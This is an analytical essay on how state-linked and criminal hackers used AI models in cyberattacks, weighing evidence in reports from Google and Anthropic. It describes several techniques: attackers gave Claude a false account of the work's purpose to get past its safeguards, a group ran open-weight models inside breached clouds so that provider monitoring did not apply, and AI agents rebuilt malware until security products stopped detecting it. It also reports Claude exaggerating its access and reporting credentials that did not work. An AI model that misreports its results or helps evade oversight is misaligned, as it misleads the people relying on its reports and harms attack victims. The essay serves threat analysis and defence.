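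Google reported that state-linked groups put a lot of effort into finding and exploiting software flaws, but it reported no finished zero-day from them. North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test published exploits. Google thought the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. Each of those checks is routine, but running thousands of them may amount to a new capability. A suspected Chinese group went further, using agents to search for and verify weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with little supervision. Google does not say whether the group broke into either target.

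### Out of the providers' sight

The May report also described Chinese groups experimenting with tools that register AI accounts automatically or pool accounts at several companies, which would let each provider see even less of a group's activity.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) described a Chinese-linked group that may no longer use AI providers at all. iTnews' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities* had described this group, UNC6508, in June. It stole data from academic, medical and military research institutions between September 2023 and November 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, Google now suspected the group of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, inside cloud systems it had broken into. The models would run on the victim's computing power, and National CIO Review's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen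 Networks* points out that the monitoring and safeguards of commercial AI platforms don't apply there.

Some headlines presented Google's suspicion as fact, including Ticong's (2026) *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*. Gizmodo quotes Google as writing that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools", which suggests it is still learning. The case is evidence about where UNC6508 runs its models, but not about how much they add to its attacks. It also gives some support to the worry that chatbot accounts show only state hackers' less careful activity. This kind of use can be caught only after someone discovers the break-in. Google has a better chance of doing that than OpenAI because it runs a large cloud business and owns Mandiant.

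Other state-linked groups were trying to automate whole attacks. SecurityBrief US reports that one Chinese group wanted Gemini's help to design a system that would observe a target's network, reason about what to do and run the scans itself. An OpenAI user in the Vixen and Keyhole Panda case had researched much the same idea a year earlier. Another Chinese group was using several models to build an automated process for breaking in and the steps that follow. A Russian group, UNC5792, experimented with bots that watch Telegram channels for information of interest to the Russian authorities, which is closer to surveillance than hacking.

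SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group rather than a state one, used a coding chatbot to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Some coverage of the September report mentions, right beside the Chinese cases, that hackers can now complete a campaign that quickly.

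### Stage 5

On 16 November 2026, Google published another report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), along with an announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). The main case was exploit_agent, a system Google's researchers found on an exposed server. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the system examines newly released software updates to work out which flaws they fix, then writes attacks for computers that haven't installed the updates. It can also try out these attacks without a hacker directing each step.

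The server also held data stolen from victims, so the project had gone beyond testing. But Google did not say how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. It said that some AI-written exploits failed and that such tools often leave traces that security teams can recognise.

The operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived' As Hackers Use AI* reports that language clues suggested the operator spoke Russian. That doesn't establish a link to the Russian state, so this case, the best known, is not evidence about state hackers. Matthews mentions two more automated systems, one used in intrusions whose targets included the US aerospace sector, but names no government behind either. Google's report did cover North Korean groups that were adding AI tools to their operations.

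"Stage 5" is a level on Google's scale for the threat. Mancini (2026), in The Hill's *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, explains that at this level AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator still involved. "Autonomous" therefore describes parts of the attack, such as turning a software update into a working exploit. By that definition, the largely AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 had arguably reached Stage 5 a year earlier. An attack can qualify regardless of who is behind it or whether it succeeds, because the definition is based on how much of the work a model does.

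The announcement also promotes a product, Google AI Threat Defense, which combines Gemini with automated patching and Mandiant's expertise. Gary McGraw's 2024 complaint about Microsoft's defensive tools also applies here. The promotion is a good reason to discount the slogan, but not to doubt that the server and the stolen data are real.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence team, said attackers were mostly still going after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale". In January 2025 Google had also written that AI let attackers work faster and do more, but took this as a sign that little had changed. The size of the increase in speed matters because defenders rely on the time between the release of a fix and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it. If software can cut that time to a few hours, an organisation that installs updates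 once a month could be exposed for weeks, even though the attackers have learned no new method.

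## Anthropic's reports on AI-run espionage, November 2025 to September 2026

A year before Google announced its "era of autonomous attacks", Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a spying campaign in which it said AI had done most of the work. OpenAI's and Google's reports had caused little argument among security researchers, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) caused a great deal, mainly because outsiders could check so little of it. Anthropic's next big report, in September 2026, included more evidence that outsiders could check.

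### How GTG-1002 used Claude

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and labelled the group behind it GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for hackers it has seen abusing AI.) The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. It built a framework that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude at once, tracked the results and connected Claude to security testing tools, most of them open source. The group also gave Claude a false account of the work's purpose.

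An attack began when a person gave Claude a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote up its findings, and a person decided whether to break in. Claude then broke in, collected passwords and, once a person had approved their use, tried them on other machines. It also searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence, but a person made the final decision about what to take. In a blog post with the same title as the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

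The report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours working through a database, and the person spends five to twenty minutes.

GTG-1002 targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at no more than four. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* questions how autonomous the campaign was, but wrongly reports that the group breached at least 30 organisations.

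Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities", so people had to review its results. Checking every claimed success uses up some of the time that automation saves. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not report how often they happened.

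### The case for blaming China

Anthropic had "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not give its reasons in the report. Klein gave some of them to CyberScoop, saying that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, told Congress in December that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

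The hours and holidays are decent evidence that the hackers had office jobs in China, but they don't show who employed them, since a private contractor would probably keep the same hours. The infrastructure could be much better evidence, but Anthropic has kept the details private. *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack techniques, uses the weaker phrase "likely China nexus". A spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex, and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

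### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign's "tactical operations". It based this on the pace of activity, the number of requests and other patterns in how the group used Claude. The figure covers work done while the attacks were running and seems to leave out the building of the framework, which people did and which Klein called the hardest part of the system.

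It is also unclear what Anthropic was counting. Its report refers to operations, work and effort, while Graham told Congress about tasks. In the report's two examples, a person's review takes up between about 1% and 14% of the total time. If Anthropic had counted requests, the human share would probably be smaller still, because at its peak Claude made several requests a second. (The blog post originally put this at thousands a second. Anthropic corrected it the next day.)

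None of these versions would measure uplift, which depends on what the same group could have done without Claude. Hackers have long had programs that scan networks and test passwords unattended. If GTG-1002 could have automated 70% of its attacks with ordinary scripts, Claude added much less than the headline figure suggests. Conversely, a model that does only 5% of the work could provide large uplift if that 5% is finding a flaw nobody in the group could have found. Google's later "Stage 5" label doesn't measure uplift either.

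Graham told Congress that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team, which is closer to an estimate of uplift. He called this preliminary and cited the 80 to 90% figure as an example of what he meant. If the operator did the remaining 10 to 20% of the work, the whole job would take five to ten people, so the team estimate may just be the percentage in another form.

Even taken at face value, Anthropic's report describes a productivity gain. Graham testified that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic called its case "a fundamental shift", whereas OpenAI had reported no new capabilities in its own cases a month earlier. Anthropic's report documented a group that used known methods, failed against most of its targets, and perhaps put so little labour into each that the failures hardly mattered.

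### The argument over the report

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise and described off-the-shelf techniques that defenders could already detect. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. The article *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without such indicators, other organisations could not tell whether they were victims too.

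The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a security specialist known as djnn, who also complained that little of the information was verifiable. The Stack contrasted the report with one that did include indicators, published a month earlier by Volexity, on UTA0388, one of the groups in OpenAI's Taiwan case.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to release them publicly. Sharing them this way may have protected many networks, but it did not help organisations that didn't receive the indicators or anyone trying to check Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) adds that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

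Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign. But she pointed out that outsiders didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. This seems the most important criticism, because estimating how much AI helped the attackers requires those facts. Anthropic's blog post had described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein conceded to CyberScoop that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

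Others suspected that the report was marketing. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it "marketing guff", and a consultant known as Kostas T rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in making its models look powerful, and its report recommends using AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that hackers had tricked their way past its safeguards. It notified the victims and the authorities and repeated the account to Congress, so inventing the intrusions would have been a big risk.

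Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. She suggested they wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham said they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. His explanation is more plausible, because dozens of state-linked groups had already used ChatGPT or Gemini despite the risk of getting caught, and they presumably weren't seeking publicity.

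Many people took the report seriously. Within two weeks, leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic to testify about what they called a "partially autonomous" operation (*Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, described the campaign as "something that actually happened." He placed all 30 or so targets in the United States, although Anthropic had called them global. Lee and the committee leaders appear to have relied on Anthropic's own account, so their belief in it doesn't independently confirm it.

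### A Russian group that automated its repairs

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Its fullest account of state hacking concerns the actor GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting that links this actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

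GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. It took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's figure includes some that may have appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance.

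The group used AI at every stage, from building target lists to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The most unusual use was maintaining its malware. AI agents checked whether security products had started to detect the group's programs and, if so, changed and rebuilt the programs until they were no longer detected.

Hackers have always rewritten malware after defenders learned to spot it, but the work took time, and that delay helped make detection useful. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted the burden back to defenders because attackers can now rebuild their tools faster than security firms can update their products. It doesn't report how long the AI agents took to rebuild tools or how often they succeeded.

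There is much better outside evidence for this case than for GTG-1002. The group had compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, and used that access to send guests to servers that delivered malware. Microsoft (2026) had already described the hotel campaign in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. It attributed the campaign to a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, citing similar techniques and victims, and had seen the hackers use AI to support "a significant portion of these operations". The two accounts aren't fully independent, since Microsoft thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for their help. But Microsoft had analysed the malware and seen compromised networks, which Anthropic could not have done from Claude accounts alone. (OpenAI does not appear to have published a case study of the group.)

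The September report also partly addresses the complaint about indicators. Martin (2026) wrote in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that security experts had largely applauded the report and that it included indicators for security teams to use. Anthropic provides them for GTG-20006, and Microsoft had published server addresses and file fingerprints for the hotel campaign. Anthropic lists none for its main Chinese case, GTG-10007, and doesn't appear to have released any publicly for GTG-1002. Easterly's questions remain open for all three groups, because a server address can help a company discover a break-in but can't show how much the attackers gained from Claude.

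### Two undergraduates in Hunan

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates studying computing at a university in the province. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

The team targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took student data from an education technology company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also ran agents that searched continuously for flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in one major security product, and the team confirmed them in its own lab. Another automated process, aimed at network equipment, produced more than a dozen "possible" zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not report how many of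 those were real.

Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but names no government sponsor. Some of the activity looks like work for a state. The team scouted foreign government networks, and 13 agents ran on a schedule to collect material such as public US military documents, which another program summarised in the style of intelligence reports. But Anthropic writes that the team's hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, which would be odd for a foreign intelligence operation. That seems to conflict with its statement that the team retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. The members could have been contractors, freelancers collecting security flaws to sell, or ambitious students building a portfolio, and several of these explanations could be true at once.

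The uncertainty about whether GTG-10007 worked for the state matters because the case would otherwise be some of the best evidence that AI gives state hackers new capabilities. Google's May report included no finished zero-day from a state-linked group. Even if the team worked for the state, it would still need to be shown that its members couldn't have found the flaws without AI. At least one of them was skilled enough to be interviewing for this kind of work.

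### Speed, scale and depth

In the September report, Anthropic defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and considers it in terms of speed, scale and depth. Speed and scale are mostly productivity gains. Depth is less clearly defined, but elsewhere the report describes access to a greater "breadth and depth of knowledge", which is closer to a new capability. The framework helps describe cases, but Anthropic doesn't score any of them on it or estimate what the hackers would have managed without AI. For example, it reports that criminals took control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, but gives no figure for how long such criminals used to need.

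Anthropic concludes from these cases that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. Its best example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who tracked 42 targets, including European political parties and media organisations, and broke into at least 14. GTG-1002 broke into no more than four of about 30. The hacktivist's campaign is good evidence that one person can now work on a scale that used to take a team. If so, investigators can no longer treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it, as Anthropic points out. The campaign doesn't show that one person with Claude can match a state, because the hacktivist's targets were probably easier than government agencies and large technology companies.

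Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The groups may still have gained new capabilities, since a known technique can be new to the group using it.

Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its finding that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations "described in this report" therefore applies only to those cases. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) quotes the finding but replaces those four words with an ellipsis, so it reads like a finding about hackers in general. Martin noted that Anthropic gave no broader figures for how much misuse it detects.

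### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

Anthropic had published a broader sample in June. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts belonged to all kinds of malicious users, and the analysis does not separate out the state-linked ones.

| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
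|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, especially writing and hiding malware. Only 54 used Claude to move through a network, as GTG-1002 did. That suggests AI-run intrusions were rare among the hackers Anthropic caught, although the share could be higher among state-linked groups. The sample also isn't random, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a provider's data usually has other gaps.

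They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that some of the increase may come from better detection. But requests for help with malware development and phishing also became somewhat less common, while requests for help finding accounts on a victim's network and automating data theft became more common. This change in requests is reasonable evidence that hackers were starting to use Claude later in their attacks. The higher scores are weaker evidence of uplift, because they also reflect how dangerous the users already were.

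GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute the score to the framework, which let Claude chain those techniques together and act on the results, something MITRE's catalogue had no category for.
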